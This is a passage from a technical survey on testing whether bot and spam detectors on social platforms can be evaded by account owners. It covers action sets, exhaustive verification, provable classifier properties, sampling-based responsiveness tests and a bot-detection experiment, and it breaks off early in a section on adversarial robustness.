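| Kireev and colleagues | Changeable at a price | Fixed | Likes and retweets, at a price |
| Chen and colleagues | Expensive | Expensive | Tweets, links, mentions, length of name and profile |

Gaming rates from these studies are therefore not comparable, even when they come from the same accounts. A flag may be secure against someone who can only post more but gameable by someone who can buy an old account.

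A platform can run a test before everyone agrees on which changes users can make, by using two action sets. The narrow set contains only the changes that everyone agrees users can make, and the wide set contains every change that nobody can rule out. If some change in the narrow set clears an account, the flag is gameable. If no change in the wide set clears it, the flag is not gameable. Only the results for the remaining flags depend on the disputed assumptions. This method works when a test checks whether any permitted change would succeed, but not when it measures the share of changes that would, because adding more changes can lower the share.

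Cheon and colleagues also suggest relaxing one constraint at a time to see how much the result changes. A platform could then see which assumptions are worth researching, such as whether old accounts are really for sale and at what price. A rough answer is enough because, as Kireev and colleagues point out, a defender needs only a lower bound on the adversary's costs. A system that is secure when changes are assumed to be cheap is still secure if they turn out to be more expensive.

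### Whether a permitted change must keep the true label

Researchers also disagree about whether an action set should include changes that alter the true label. Kothari and colleagues would exclude these changes, since their threat model covers only changes to spurious features.

Kireev and colleagues drop this requirement. They acknowledge that it is common in research on adversarial examples but call it counterproductive for tables of features. They consider an attack a real threat whenever the adversary reaches their goal with a change that is possible and within their budget. This argument has some merit, since fraud costs a platform money whatever label a researcher would give the altered record. The choice makes little difference in their Twitter experiment, because a bot is still a bot after its owner buys it an older account and some likes.

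The difference between gaming a classifier and really changing matters more in the experiment on home loans, where applicants can raise their income at a cost of $1 for each extra dollar. Someone who really earns more may also be more likely to repay, but the experiment would count their approval as a successful attack. In moderation, the same approach would count a spammer who stopped spamming, or a user who rewrote an insult as polite disagreement, as a successful attacker. The measured rate of gaming would then include people who did what the platform wanted.

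Kireev and colleagues require their adversary to profit, and they define an attack's utility as its gain minus its cost. This requirement would screen out many harmless changes, because a spammer who removes the link from an advertisement gains little when the classifier clears it. But in most of their experiments they assume that the gain stays the same whatever the adversary changes, so the requirement doesn't screen out these changes.

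Kothari and colleagues' requirement would exclude such changes, but it can be hard to apply because the features often don't show whether the true label has changed. If an account posts 100 more replies, the numbers are the same whether a program or the owner wrote the replies. A tester therefore has to define actions by what the user does, such as "the program sends more replies", and include only those that leave the account a bot.

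Even then, not every gameable flag is a security problem. Cheon and colleagues count gameable flags among all accounts the classifier labels as bots, which can include genuine accounts flagged by mistake. If the owner of a genuine account gets it cleared by posting more, its true label hasn't changed and the platform's decision is now correct. To measure the harm from gaming, a test should report results for real bots separately.

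A better action set can't fully solve the problem of reformed accounts. If a bot and a former bot have identical features, the classifier has to give them the same decision, and the platform can tell them apart only by collecting other information.

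## Proofs and exhaustive checks

The most thorough way to test a flag is to run the classifier on every point the user can reach. Kothari and colleagues developed this method for lending and call it recourse verification. Before deploying a model, a lender can check whether it would reject anyone who has no way to get approved. Kothari and colleagues call such a rejection a fixed prediction.

A platform can run the same computation but interpret the result in the opposite way. It usually wants its flags on bots to be fixed, meaning that no action in the action set removes them, so a single reachable point that the classifier clears proves that a flag is gameable. This assumes that no change in the action set would stop the account from being a bot.

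### Listing every reachable point

The method has five steps:

1. Start a list that contains only the account's present features.
2. Find the smallest permitted action that remains, measured by adding up the sizes of the changes to all features.
3. Add the resulting point to the list and rule out that action.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no permitted action remains.
5. Run the classifier on every point in the list.

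Step 2 is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Standard solvers can solve these problems or prove that they have no solution. For each earlier action, an added constraint requires the next action to differ from it in at least one feature. When the solver reports that no action satisfies all the constraints, the list is complete.

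The toy account from the previous section is new and has no posts or photo. Its owner can add posts and a photo, and the classifier clears accounts that have at least two of the three features.

| Round | Smallest action left | Point added (old, posted, photo) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0, 0, 0) | Flagged |
| 1 | Add posts | (0, 1, 0) | Flagged |
| 2 | Add a photo | (0, 0, 1) | Flagged |
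| 3 | Add both | (0, 1, 1) | Cleared |
| 4 | None | | |

The classifier clears one of the four points, so users can game the flag. Adding posts and adding a photo are equally small changes, so the solver could have found either one first.

The list grows quickly as features are added. Splitting the features into independent groups, as in the previous section, saves the solver much of the work. If three groups have 10, 20 and 30 reachable values, the solver has to find only those 60 values, which combine into 6,000 points. The tester may still have to run the classifier on all 6,000, because its decision depends on the three groups together, but can stop at the first point the classifier clears.

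The lists don't depend on the classifier, so a platform that retrains its model every week can keep them and repeat only the last step. It can compare models the same way. On one credit dataset, Kothari and colleagues found two models with almost the same AUC, 0.788 and 0.785, but the first gave fixed predictions to 22.3% of the applicants it rejected and the second to 31.3%. A platform that found a similar gap between two bot detectors could choose the one with more fixed flags and lose almost no accuracy.

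The method works on any type of model because it uses only the model's decisions. But it needs features with a limited number of values, and it can't handle probabilistic downstream effects. Raw counts often produce too many combinations to check. In Cheon and colleagues' interaction model for the twitterbot data, an account that starts with no tweets, retweets or replies can reach more than 700 billion combinations of those three counts. A tester can group the counts into bands, as Kothari and colleagues did with continuous features, or check a random sample of points.

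### What each answer establishes

The method returns "yes" if it finds a permitted action that gets the account cleared, and "no" if it has checked every reachable point and the classifier flags them all. If it has checked only some points and found none that pass, it abstains. On the toy account, it would have abstained if the tester had stopped after round 2, and it would have returned "no" if the classifier had required all three features.

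Abstaining saves work because a tester can start with a short list for every flagged account and complete the list only for accounts whose short list contains no cleared point.

As with the narrow and wide action sets in the previous section, a "yes" is conclusive if users can take every action in the set, and a "no" is conclusive only if the set includes everything they can do.

An action set copied from lending research could easily mislead a tester of moderation classifiers. Kothari and colleagues recommend using only constraints that nobody could dispute, such as that a person's age can't fall. This makes the action set generous, so a finding that no allowed change would alter the decision is reliable, and that is the finding that reveals a problem in lending. In moderation, the worrying result is that some change would work, but with a generous set it may be a change that no spammer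 could make.

A "yes" is also easy to check, because anyone with access to the classifier can run it on the changed account. But it doesn't show how easily a user would find the change, because the answer is the same whether the classifier clears one of 6,000 reachable points or half of them.

### Gaming that no detector can prevent

A tester can sometimes prove, without running a classifier, that an account can game it. Kothari and colleagues prove a theorem about loan applicants that also applies to bots. If a platform has data on 1,000 human accounts, and a certain bot could exactly copy the features of 50 of them, then that bot can game every detector that wrongly flags fewer than 5% of the 1,000.

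The proof uses the pigeonhole principle. A detector that wrongly flags fewer than 5% of the humans flags at most 49 of them, so it clears at least one of the 50 within the bot's reach. The bot's owner can give the bot the same features as that human, and the detector will then clear the bot too.

In general, if a bot can copy the features of k out of n human accounts, it can evade any detector that wrongly flags less than k/n of the human accounts. This holds for any detector that uses the same features, including more sophisticated ones built later. To stop this bot from evading detection, the platform would have to flag all 50 human accounts that the bot can copy or collect a feature that it can't copy.

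The theorem is useful only when the features of many humans exactly match reachable points. Thousands of accounts will share the same values for three yes/no features, but hardly any will share exact counts of tweets, replies and links, and k/n will then be close to zero. A low k/n doesn't mean that a detector is secure, because the detector may also clear points where the data contain no humans.

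### Impossible changes and missed changes

Many tools suggest how a rejected loan applicant could get approved, but a tester who uses one on flagged accounts risks getting wrong answers. Kothari and colleagues compared two of these tools, AR and DiCE, with the exhaustive method. AR works only on linear models such as logistic regression, while DiCE works on any model. Both sometimes suggested a change that the action set doesn't permit (a loophole) and sometimes failed to find a change when a permitted one existed (a blindspot).

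Across three credit datasets, loopholes affected between 2.2% and 57.7% of rejected applicants, and blindspots affected up to 21.1%, depending on the tool, the model and the dataset. Because these rates come from credit data, they may be quite different for bots. The table gives the results for DiCE on models trained with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, as percentages of the applicants each model rejected.

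| Credit dataset | Could get approved | DiCE suggested a permitted change | DiCE suggested an impossible change | DiCE missed a permitted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity (5,842 people) | 77.7% | 15.2% | 42.1% | 21.1% |
| German credit (1,000 people) | 92.9% | 70.2% | 23.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit (120,268 people) | 83.5% | 43.8% | 34.7% | 5.0% |

The loopholes came from constraints that tie several features together, which neither tool could enforce. They can be hard to spot by eye when a suggestion changes many features, and in the home equity data, about 27% of applicants received a suggestion that changed at least five. A tester can remove loopholes by checking each suggestion against the action set with a mixed-integer program, but this doesn't help with blindspots, which are changes the tool failed to suggest.

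Kothari and colleagues consider blindspots the less harmful error because the tool's output shows that it found nothing. That is reasonable in lending, where this result prompts someone to investigate. In moderation, a platform could take "no change found" as reassurance and conclude that a flag is secure when users can game it.

### Accounts that do not exist yet

Even a complete check of a platform's current accounts doesn't cover the ones that spammers open later. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* describes a method that checks a whole region, including combinations of features that no current account has. In its experiments, a region contains every possible account with the same values for the fixed features. The method works only for linear classifiers.

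It relies on Farkas' lemma, a result about systems of linear inequalities. If such a system has no solution, there is always a way to multiply some of the inequalities by positive numbers and add them up to get a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1. Take the stricter toy classifier, which clears an account only if it is old (x₁ = 1), has posted (x₂ = 1) and has a photo (x₃ = 1). Any new account that got through would have to satisfy all of these:

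- x₁ ≤ 0, because the account is new and its owner can't change that
- x₂ ≤ 1 and x₃ ≤ 1, because these are yes/no features
- −x₁ − x₂ − x₃ ≤ −3, because the classifier requires all three

Adding the four inequalities gives 0 ≤ −1, a contradiction, which proves that no new account can pass, whatever posts or photo it starts with. The method searches for the largest set of accounts for which it can find such a contradiction. The search took less than five seconds per region on average.

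The researchers divided one dataset, made up of Twitter accounts, into 20 regions. The method proved that no possible account in one of these regions could get cleared. Checking only the accounts in the training data suggested that this was true of five regions, which was wrong for four of them. Checking 100 random points in each region also produced four errors. No account in the held-out data exposed these errors, which is some reassurance if future accounts resemble past ones, but a spammer who is free to design new accounts has no reason to make them similar.

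### Properties that hold for every input

Chen and colleagues go further and train classifiers that provably satisfy certain rules for every possible input. Their classifiers give each account a score F(x) and flag the account if the score is zero or more. The logistic formula, 1/(1 + e^(−F(x))), turns the score into a probability that the account is spam. Several of the rules concern the features listed in the previous section that users can change with little time, effort or money.

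The table gives the five rules and the settings that Chen and colleagues used for Twitter spam accounts.

| Property | Requirement | Setting for Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | When one chosen feature rises and the others stay the same, the score never falls (or, for some features, never rises). | Never falls with accounts followed, two measures of links, or name length. Never rises with account age or followers. |
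| Stability | Changing one low-cost feature moves the score by at most c. | c = 8 |
| High confidence | If the probability of spam is above a threshold, changing one low-cost feature can't clear the account. | 98% |
| Redundancy | Above the same threshold, changing features within one group can't clear the account. The user has to change at least two groups. | Four groups: name and profile length, tweet counts, links, and mentions |
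| Small neighborhood | Small changes to all features at once move the score by a limited amount. | Changes of up to 10% of a feature's standard deviation move the score by at most 5. |

Some of these guarantees are weaker than they sound. Monotonicity in the number of accounts followed stops a spammer from escaping a flag by following more people, but not by unfollowing them, which is free. Monotonicity in follower count is more useful, because an operator has to gain followers to lower the score, and that costs money.

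The stability setting is also loose. A 98% probability of spam corresponds to a score of about 3.9. If changing one feature can lower the score by 8, it can take that account to −4.1, a probability below 2%. Stability alone therefore protects a flag from a change to one feature only if the score is at least 8, a probability of about 99.97%. The high-confidence rule covers flags between 98% and that level, but flags below 98% have little protection.

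The high-confidence rule also leaves out actions that affect several features, such as posting more tweets, and the redundancy rule covers only some of them. Suppose an account has 100 tweets, 80 of them with links, and its owner posts 100 more without links or mentions. This raises the tweet counts and cuts the share of tweets with links from 80% to 40%. This one simple action changes at least two of the groups, so neither rule applies. Basing the rules on an interaction model would cover such actions.

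### Training a classifier to satisfy the rules

Chen and colleagues build their classifier from statements such as "if fewer than 28.5% of the account's tweets contain links and it has fewer than 1,430 followers, subtract 1.71 from the score". The score is the sum of the values from the statements that apply. Any collection of decision trees can be written in this form, with one statement for each endpoint of each tree.

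This structure makes it possible to cover every input, even when a feature has endless possible values, because the score depends only on which conditions are true. To check a rule, the verifier describes two hypothetical accounts, one before a change and one after, using a 0/1 variable for each condition and each statement. It adds constraints to keep the variables consistent (for example, an account with fewer than 100 followers must also have fewer than 1,000) and another requiring the two accounts to break the rule. Any solution that an integer-program solver finds is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the rule holds for every possible account.

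Training alternates between checking the classifier and repairing it. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a small Twitter classifier that has two features, followers and the share of tweets with links. The rule is that changing this share must not move the score by more than 1.

1. The verifier finds an account with 2,000 followers whose score moves by 1.31 when its share of links goes from 0.9 to 0.223.
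2. One statement applies before the change and another applies after it. The trainer adds a constraint that the values of these two statements must differ by at most 1.
3. The trainer adjusts the classifier to fit the data as well as possible while obeying this constraint and all earlier ones.
4. The verifier checks the new classifier, and the loop continues until it finds no counterexample.

The full method then adds another decision tree to improve accuracy and repairs the larger classifier in the same way. The process can fail if the constraints contradict each other, although in the experiments it found accurate classifiers that met all the chosen rules. For Twitter spam accounts, the median training time was 29 hours, compared with about a minute for an ordinary XGBoost model.

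### What the guarantees cost

Chen and colleagues trained on 36,000 Twitter accounts and tested on 4,000 others. The ordinary XGBoost model broke all five rules.

| Rules the classifier provably satisfies | Spam accounts flagged | Genuine accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary XGBoost) | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| Trained for monotonicity | 83.2% | 3.2% |
| Trained for stability | 86.0% | 2.1% |
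| Trained for high confidence | 86.1% | 2.6% |
| Trained for redundancy | 85.5% | 3.2% |
| Trained for small neighborhood | 83.9% | 2.5% |
| Trained for all five | 81.6% | 2.4% |

The classifier that satisfied all five rules flagged a share of spam accounts 5.4 percentage points lower than the ordinary model did, and a share of genuine accounts 0.1 points higher. For every 1,000 spam accounts, the platform would miss 54 more if no owner tried to evade detection. That is worthwhile if more than 54 of the 1,000 would have evaded the ordinary model in ways that the rules prevent. The experiment doesn't show whether that many would, because a single counterexample is enough to break a rule, even if no real account resembles it.

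Stricter settings reduce accuracy further. When Chen and colleagues trained for stability alone and lowered c from 8 to 2, the share of spam accounts flagged fell from 86.0% to 83.3%, and the share of genuine accounts flagged rose from 2.1% to 2.9%.

A simpler defence is to remove the low-cost features, but this can discard a lot of useful information. In a separate dataset of links posted on Twitter, a model that used only high-cost features had an AUC of 0.961 and caught 79.9% of spam links. A model that kept the low-cost features but satisfied the high-confidence rule had an AUC of 0.986 and caught 97.6%.

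Like any accuracy figures measured on held-out data, these may partly reflect how the data were collected, and a proof about the classifier's behaviour can't correct for that. The Twitter accounts come from Caverlee-2011, where the creation date was a spurious cue, and account age is one of the classifier's features.

### Larger tree models

The Twitter classifiers in these experiments combined at most ten trees, and many practical models are larger. A recent method for finding sensitive cases scales to 800 trees, according to *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026), a study of models that predict earthquake damage.

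Other researchers measure how widespread a weakness is, whereas earlier methods stopped at one counterexample. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) divides all possible inputs into regions where the model's score is constant, then counts the regions from which changing only chosen features can move the score by more than a set amount. The paper presents this as a test of fairness, in which the chosen features are ones such as race or sex. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) also treats robustness across all inputs as a form of fairness. To test for manipulation, a platform could instead choose the features that spammers can change.

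The count would still not be a gaming rate, because a large change in the score doesn't always change the decision, and a region counts the same whether it contains a million real accounts or none. Naik and colleagues' main experiments also let the chosen feature cross only one of the model's thresholds, but a bot that posts 10,000 extra tweets might cross dozens.

Even this limited problem is hard to solve at scale. Naik and colleagues tried 3,194 test cases with 10 to 100 trees, some from a dataset of web spam, and allowed 30 minutes for each. Their tool finished 1,552, more than twice as many as the next best tool. Among models with more than 400 thresholds, their tool finished fewer than half of the cases.

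They also found that models trained on census data about income had fewer sensitive regions, and almost the same accuracy, when the penalty on complexity was stronger. If the same is true of bot detectors, a platform could reduce gaming with little loss of accuracy by choosing a simpler model. It could test this by counting gameable flags before and after the change.

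## Statistical tests by sampling, and the bot-detection experiment

Checking every point an account can reach is impractical when there are billions of them, and it can't handle effects that depend on chance, such as how many people follow a bot back. Cheon and colleagues avoid both problems by testing a random sample of these points. They first posted their paper in July 2025 and have since changed its title. The NeurIPS machine learning conference lists versions of it as *Reliable Models via Responsiveness Verification* and *Statistical Inference for Model Responsiveness Audits*.

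### Responsiveness

The method measures the responsiveness of a flag, which is the probability that a change drawn at random from the interaction model gets the account cleared. For a classifier f and an account with features x,

ρ(x) = Pr[ f(x + a + ε) = cleared ]

where a is an action from the action set A(x) and ε is its downstream effect. By default every action in A(x) has the same chance of being drawn. Cheon and colleagues chose this default because testers may not know in advance which actions will expose a failure.

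The new account in the toy example can reach four points, and the classifier clears one of them, so the responsiveness of its flag is 1/4. If the owner can also buy an old account, the classifier clears four of eight points and the responsiveness is 1/2. For the stricter classifier that requires all three features, the responsiveness is 0 without the option to buy an old account and 1/8 with it.

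Downstream effects can make the outcome of a single action uncertain. Suppose an account owner can either do nothing or follow 1,000 people. The classifier clears the account only if at least 100 of them follow back, which happens 30% of the time. The responsiveness is then 1/2 × 0.3, or 15%.

### Drawing the sample

Suppose an account has 40 posts, 5 links and no photo. Its owner can add up to 100 posts and a photo, and each new post has a 30% chance of containing a link. The sampler would work like this:

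1. **Group the linked features.** Posts and links form one group, and the photo forms another.
2. **Propose an action for each group.** The sampler might draw "add 10 posts" for the first group and "add a photo" for the second.
3. **Reject impossible actions.** A mixed-integer program checks each proposal against its group's constraints, and the sampler redraws any that fail.
4. **Add the downstream effects.** The sampler draws the number of new links, say 3.
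5. **Run the classifier.** The account now has 50 posts, 8 links and a photo, and the classifier either flags or clears it.

The sampler repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has n results. If the classifier clears k of them, the estimated responsiveness is k/n. This estimate is unbiased and approaches the true value as n grows.

If all proposals are equally likely and the sampler rejects the impossible ones, the remaining actions are still equally likely. For small groups of features, such as a single feature or a one-hot code, the sampler can list the allowed values instead of rejecting proposals.

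The sampler needs only black-box access to the classifier, so an outside auditor could use it. A Python package on PyPI lets testers write action sets and build reachable sets. It accompanies *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, an earlier paper by Cheon and others.

Importance sampling lets testers draw the actions they suspect more often and correct for it afterwards. Suppose an account can add anywhere from 0 to 9,999 tweets, and the tester wants half the draws to add fewer than 1,000. These actions would normally make up 10% of the draws, so each such draw gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The others get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the cleared draws, divided by the total number of draws.

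Cheon and colleagues leave this out of their default method because the tester would have to choose suitable probabilities separately for each account, and because an action given a probability of zero would never appear in the sample, which no weighting can correct.

### Three uses of a sample

The simplest use of sampling is to disprove the claim that no user can remove a certain flag. One sampled point that the classifier does not flag is enough, and the tester can keep it for debugging or to check whether a later version of the classifier has the same weakness.

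The chance of finding at least one cleared point in n draws is 1 − (1 − ρ)ⁿ. Ten draws would find one for the toy account 94% of the time. But if the classifier clears just one of 6,000 reachable points, 59 draws would find it about 1% of the time. Uniform sampling is therefore inefficient for finding rare weaknesses.

Sampling can also estimate responsiveness with a margin of error. *Reliable Models via Responsiveness Verification* describes this as estimating a failure probability. A platform could use the estimates to rank its flags and review the most responsive ones first.

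The third use is a formal test of whether responsiveness is below some threshold τ. According to *Statistical Inference for Model Responsiveness Audits*, an off-the-shelf model is good enough if auditors find negligible unwanted responsiveness. If they find a material amount, the platform has reason to redesign the model or change its policy. The auditors' conclusion depends on τ, which the statistical method does not determine.

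### The test and its sample size

The test assumes that the flag is responsive (ρ ≥ τ) and certifies it as unresponsive only if the sample gives enough evidence to reject that assumption. The tester also chooses α, the highest acceptable chance of wrongly certifying a responsive flag, which Cheon and colleagues set at 5%.

The tester calculates an upper bound on responsiveness from k cleared points in n draws. The bound is the 1 − α quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. If the true responsiveness were higher than this bound, the probability of drawing k or fewer cleared points would be below α. The test certifies the flag as unresponsive if the bound is below τ. For example, 3 cleared points in 100 draws give an upper bound of 7.6%, so the test certifies the flag at a threshold of 10% but not at 5%.

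The smallest useful sample is one in which the classifier clears nothing. With k = 0, the Beta distribution has parameters 1 and n, and the probability that it assigns to values up to p is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1 − α gives an upper bound of

p = 1 − α^(1/n)

For the test to certify the flag, this has to be less than τ. Rearranging gives α^(1/n) > 1 − τ, and taking logarithms gives ln(α) > n ln(1 − τ). Since ln(1 − τ) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

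n > ln(α) / ln(1 − τ)

A simpler argument gives the same formula. If ρ were at least τ, the chance that all n draws stay flagged would be at most (1 − τ)ⁿ, and the tester needs this bound to be less than α.

With α = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, the formula gives 2.996/0.1054 = 28.4, so the tester needs 29 draws. The table also shows how many draws the test would need if the classifier cleared exactly one of them.

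| Threshold τ | Draws needed if none clear | Draws needed if one clears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 93 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 |

The number of draws needed doesn't depend on how many features the classifier has or how many points the user can reach. Fifty-nine draws are enough whether there are 6,000 reachable points or 700 billion. But the tester learns only that successful changes are rare among the permitted ones, which may offer little assurance against someone who searches for them.

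A flag can fail the test without being gameable at the chosen threshold. Suppose a tester makes 59 draws with τ = 0.05. If none clear, the test certifies the flag as unresponsive. To show with the same confidence that responsiveness is above 5%, the tester needs at least 7 cleared draws. A count from 1 to 6 is inconclusive.

This middle range can be large. A flag with a true responsiveness of 1% would have at least one cleared draw out of 59 about 45% of the time. A tester who counted every uncertified flag as gameable would overstate the problem, so it is worth making more than the minimum number of draws.

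Testing many flags creates the opposite risk. If 1,000 flags each had a responsiveness of exactly 5%, about 50 would pass by chance. Cheon and colleagues suggest repeating the sampling or applying a correction for multiple tests. The simplest correction divides α by the number of flags. For 1,000 flags, this raises the minimum from 59 draws per flag to 194, which still takes little compute for most classifiers.

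### A check against exact answers

Cheon and colleagues checked how well the method works by comparing it with exhaustive enumeration on the German credit data. All the features are discrete, so the team could list every reachable point and calculate the exact responsiveness of each prediction. The classifier was an XGBoost model, and the test used τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05.

With 30 draws per applicant, the estimates differed from the exact values by an average of 4.4 percentage points. The test never certified a prediction as unresponsive when its true responsiveness was above the threshold. The paper calls this error a false alarm, but in moderation it would lead the platform to treat a gameable flag as secure. The test certified 88.0% of the predictions with a responsiveness of 5% or less as unresponsive.

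That detection rate is probably higher than a platform should expect for borderline flags. With 30 draws and a threshold of 10%, a single cleared point prevents certification. A prediction with a responsiveness of exactly 5% would have only a 21% chance of producing no cleared points in 30 draws. For the overall rate to reach 88%, most predictions must have had a much lower responsiveness, and many were probably at zero. Reliably certifying flags with a responsiveness of 5% would take roughly 300 draws each.

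The check also used the same action set for the sample and the exact calculation, so it shows that the sampler gives the right answer under given assumptions but does not test those assumptions.

### Varying the assumptions

If repeating the test under several plausible interaction models produces different results, the platform can't make a reliable claim until it learns more about what users can do.

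Cheon and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be rearrested within three years, relaxing one constraint at a time to see which was responsible for a result. The interaction model let people hypothetically erase their criminal records, but 17.3% of those predicted to be rearrested still had fixed predictions, meaning here that the test put their responsiveness below 10%. Responsiveness rose most when people could change personal characteristics that the interaction model had treated as fixed, such as a history of drug abuse. The prediction model evidently relied on these characteristics more than on criminal records.

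### The bot-detection experiment

Cheon and colleagues used the method to choose a bot detector that would be hard to game. They trained 901 penalized regressions on the twitterbot data. These are linear models that give each feature a weight, with a penalty during training that pushes the weights towards zero. One kind of penalty can remove a feature altogether, while another only shrinks its weight. The models used different strengths and mixtures of the two.

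The researchers then compared four ways of choosing a model:

- **Ignore gaming.** Consider all 901 models.
- **Use fixed features only.** Train 370 separate models that use none of the features that users can change.
- **Test with a convex relaxation.** Run the responsiveness test on a simplified version of the reachable set, which is easier to compute with, and keep the models that pass.
- **Test with the exact interaction model.** Run the test with all the constraints enforced, and keep the models that pass.

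In each case, the researchers picked the remaining model with the highest AUC on validation data. They counted a bot flag as gameable if its responsiveness was at least 5%, and a model passed if no more than 10% of its bot flags in the validation data were gameable. A passing model could therefore still have many gameable flags.

| How they chose the model | Models that qualified | AUC on test data | Gameable flags, as reported by the procedure | Gameable flags under the exact model |
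|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore gaming | 901 of 901 | 0.763 | 63.0% | 60.0% |
| Fixed features only | 370 of 370 | 0.570 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Convex relaxation | 687 of 901 | 0.754 | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| Exact interaction model | 76 of 901 | 0.727 | 9.9% | 9.9% |

The model that used only fixed features was little better than guessing. Its result of zero is also true by definition, because nobody can change those features in the interaction model. But they include follower counts, so an operator who buys followers might well be able to game the classifier.

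The exact procedure gave a much better trade-off. Compared with ignoring gaming, it cut the gameable share from 60.0% to 9.9% and lowered the AUC by 0.036. Cheon and colleagues conclude that a platform may be able to find a reasonably accurate model that resists gaming just by testing the models it already has, without special training against attacks.

The chosen model was just under the 10% limit, at 9.3% on the validation data. This is expected if more accurate models also tend to be easier to game, because the search will then tend to select models close to the limit. A stricter limit would probably have reduced accuracy further, and a platform would benefit from comparing several limits before choosing one.

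The convex procedure was the most misleading of the four. It passed 687 models, at least 611 of which failed the exact test. The model it selected appeared to have no gameable flags in the test data, but it was nearly as gameable as the model chosen without a test.

### Why a looser set can report less gaming

This last result seems backwards. A convex relaxation fills in the gaps between the points that users can reach, so it might let a yes/no feature take the value 0.5. This makes the reachable set larger, and a user with more options should find it easier to get cleared.

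That would be true if the test checked whether any change works. But responsiveness is the share of changes that work, so adding changes that fail lowers it even though the successful ones are still available. For example, suppose the toy account's classifier also flags any account with links in its profile. The new account has none, but its owner could add up to nine.

| What the tester allows | Reachable points | Points the classifier clears | Responsiveness | Gameable at a 5% threshold? |
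|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding posts and a photo | 4 | 1 | 25% | Yes |
| Adding posts, a photo and up to nine links | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | No |
| Adding posts and a photo, with values between 0 and 1 allowed | A filled square | One corner | 0% | No |

In the second row, the owner has gained only an option that never helps. They can still get through by adding posts and a photo, but the test now classes the flag as secure.

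The third row is a convex relaxation. The classifier clears an account when its three features add up to at least 2. A new account has a zero for age, so it passes only if both other features equal 1. Only one corner of the square qualifies, and a random draw has no chance of landing on it.

The result also depends on the classifier's exact cutoff, even when changing it makes no difference to real accounts. If the classifier required a total of at least 1.5, it would make the same decisions about every real account, because their totals are whole numbers. But it would clear only one eighth of the square, so the relaxed responsiveness would be 12.5%. With a cutoff of 1.1, the figure would be 40.5%, above the true 25%. A relaxation can therefore overstate gaming as well as understate it.

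The understatement gets worse when a user has to change many features. Suppose four yes/no features must all be switched on, and the classifier's cutoff is a total of 3.5. One of the 16 real combinations passes, a share of 6.25%, which is just above the threshold. In the relaxed set, the share is 0.26%.

The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Cheon and colleagues describe the procedure as a convex relaxation of the reachable set, and a relaxation contains every point in the original set. A search for any cleared point would therefore have reported at least as much gaming as the exact check. The reported share could fall to zero only because the test counted flags by their responsiveness. The baseline figures also fit this explanation. If the relaxed set also produced the 63.0% for the first model, it slightly overstated gaming in that model and missed almost all of it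 in the third.

However, an appendix calls the same procedure a "convex perturbation check". If that means it covers only a region of small changes around each account, it would leave out large changes that users can make, and this alone would explain the low figure. Cheon and colleagues conclude that a test needs an accurate description of what users can do, which is sound on either reading.

The same problem can arise without any relaxation. Suppose a flagged account has 100 tweets, and the classifier would clear it if the owner added between 50 and 500 more. With an upper bound of 35,000 tweets, only 1.3% of the possible additions work, so the flag counts as secure. With an upper bound of 5,000 tweets, 9.2% work and the flag counts as gameable, even though the same additions would clear the account in both cases.

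Grouping the counts into bands would change the figure again, because each band would then be equally likely. Testers should report the ranges and units they used. They should also record whether any draw cleared the account, since adding actions that fail can't change a "yes" to a "no". They should do the same in the constraint analysis, because removing a constraint could give a user a new way to get past the classifier and still lower the average responsiveness.

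### How much weight the experiment can bear

The 60.0% and 9.9% figures are exact only under the interaction model, and the model's published rules contradict each other about account age and links. The size of the improvement is uncertain until someone repeats the experiment with corrected rules.

The large ranges for tweets, retweets and replies cause another problem. In a linear model, each extra tweet moves the score in the same direction. If tweeting makes an account look human, draws that add tens of thousands of tweets may clear nearly every bot. If it makes an account look automated, those draws will keep the account flagged, even if its owner could evade detection by adding only a few replies. Uniform sampling rarely tests such small changes, because almost every draw changes all three counts by a lot.

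The dataset is also small and dates from 2017. If the test data contained about 700 accounts, the standard error of each AUC would be roughly 0.02, so small differences between the models may be due to chance. A random forest that Hays and colleagues trained on other benchmarks did little better than guessing on this one, so the accuracy and gaming rates of these models may not hold for other accounts.

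The gameable share also ignores how many bots each model flags. A model that flags 1,000 bots with a gameable share of 60% has 400 secure flags, while one that flags 400 bots with a gameable share of 10% has only 360. AUC doesn't show which model is better, because it measures how well a model ranks accounts, regardless of the threshold the platform sets for a flag. A platform should compare how many real bots each model would still catch after gaming.

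The sampling method works on any classifier, but all 901 models in the experiment were linear, so the results give no evidence about how gameable neural networks or large tree models are on this task. For linear models, testers don't need sampling. If the downstream effects are certain and the constraints are linear, a mixed-integer program can find the permitted action that lowers an account's bot score the most. If that action doesn't clear the account, no other permitted action will. Running this program on the chosen model would show how many of the flags that count as secure at the 5% threshold can't be removed by any permitted action.

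## Adversarial robustness evaluation and how responsiveness tests differ from it

Researchers usually test a classifier against an adversary by searching for the single most damaging change to an input. They developed this approach mainly for images, to measure adversarial robustness, which is a classifier's ability to withstand adversarial examples. These are inputs deliberately altered so that the classifier gets them wrong.

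### The standard test

For an input x with true label y, the tester looks for the altered input x′ that solves

maximise ℓ(f(x′), y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here ℓ is the loss, which grows as the output of the classifier f moves away from the true label, and ε is the largest distance allowed. The value of p determines the measure of distance, which is the number of changed features for p = 0, the straight-line distance for p = 2, and the largest change to any one feature for p = ∞.

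A common search method is projected gradient descent. It repeatedly changes the input in a direction that increases the loss, and if a change takes the input further than ε from the original, the method moves it back within that distance. This requires access to the model's inner workings, but other methods need only its outputs. The tester runs the search on many inputs and reports either the success rate, which is the share of decisions the search flipped, or the robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs the classifier still gets right.

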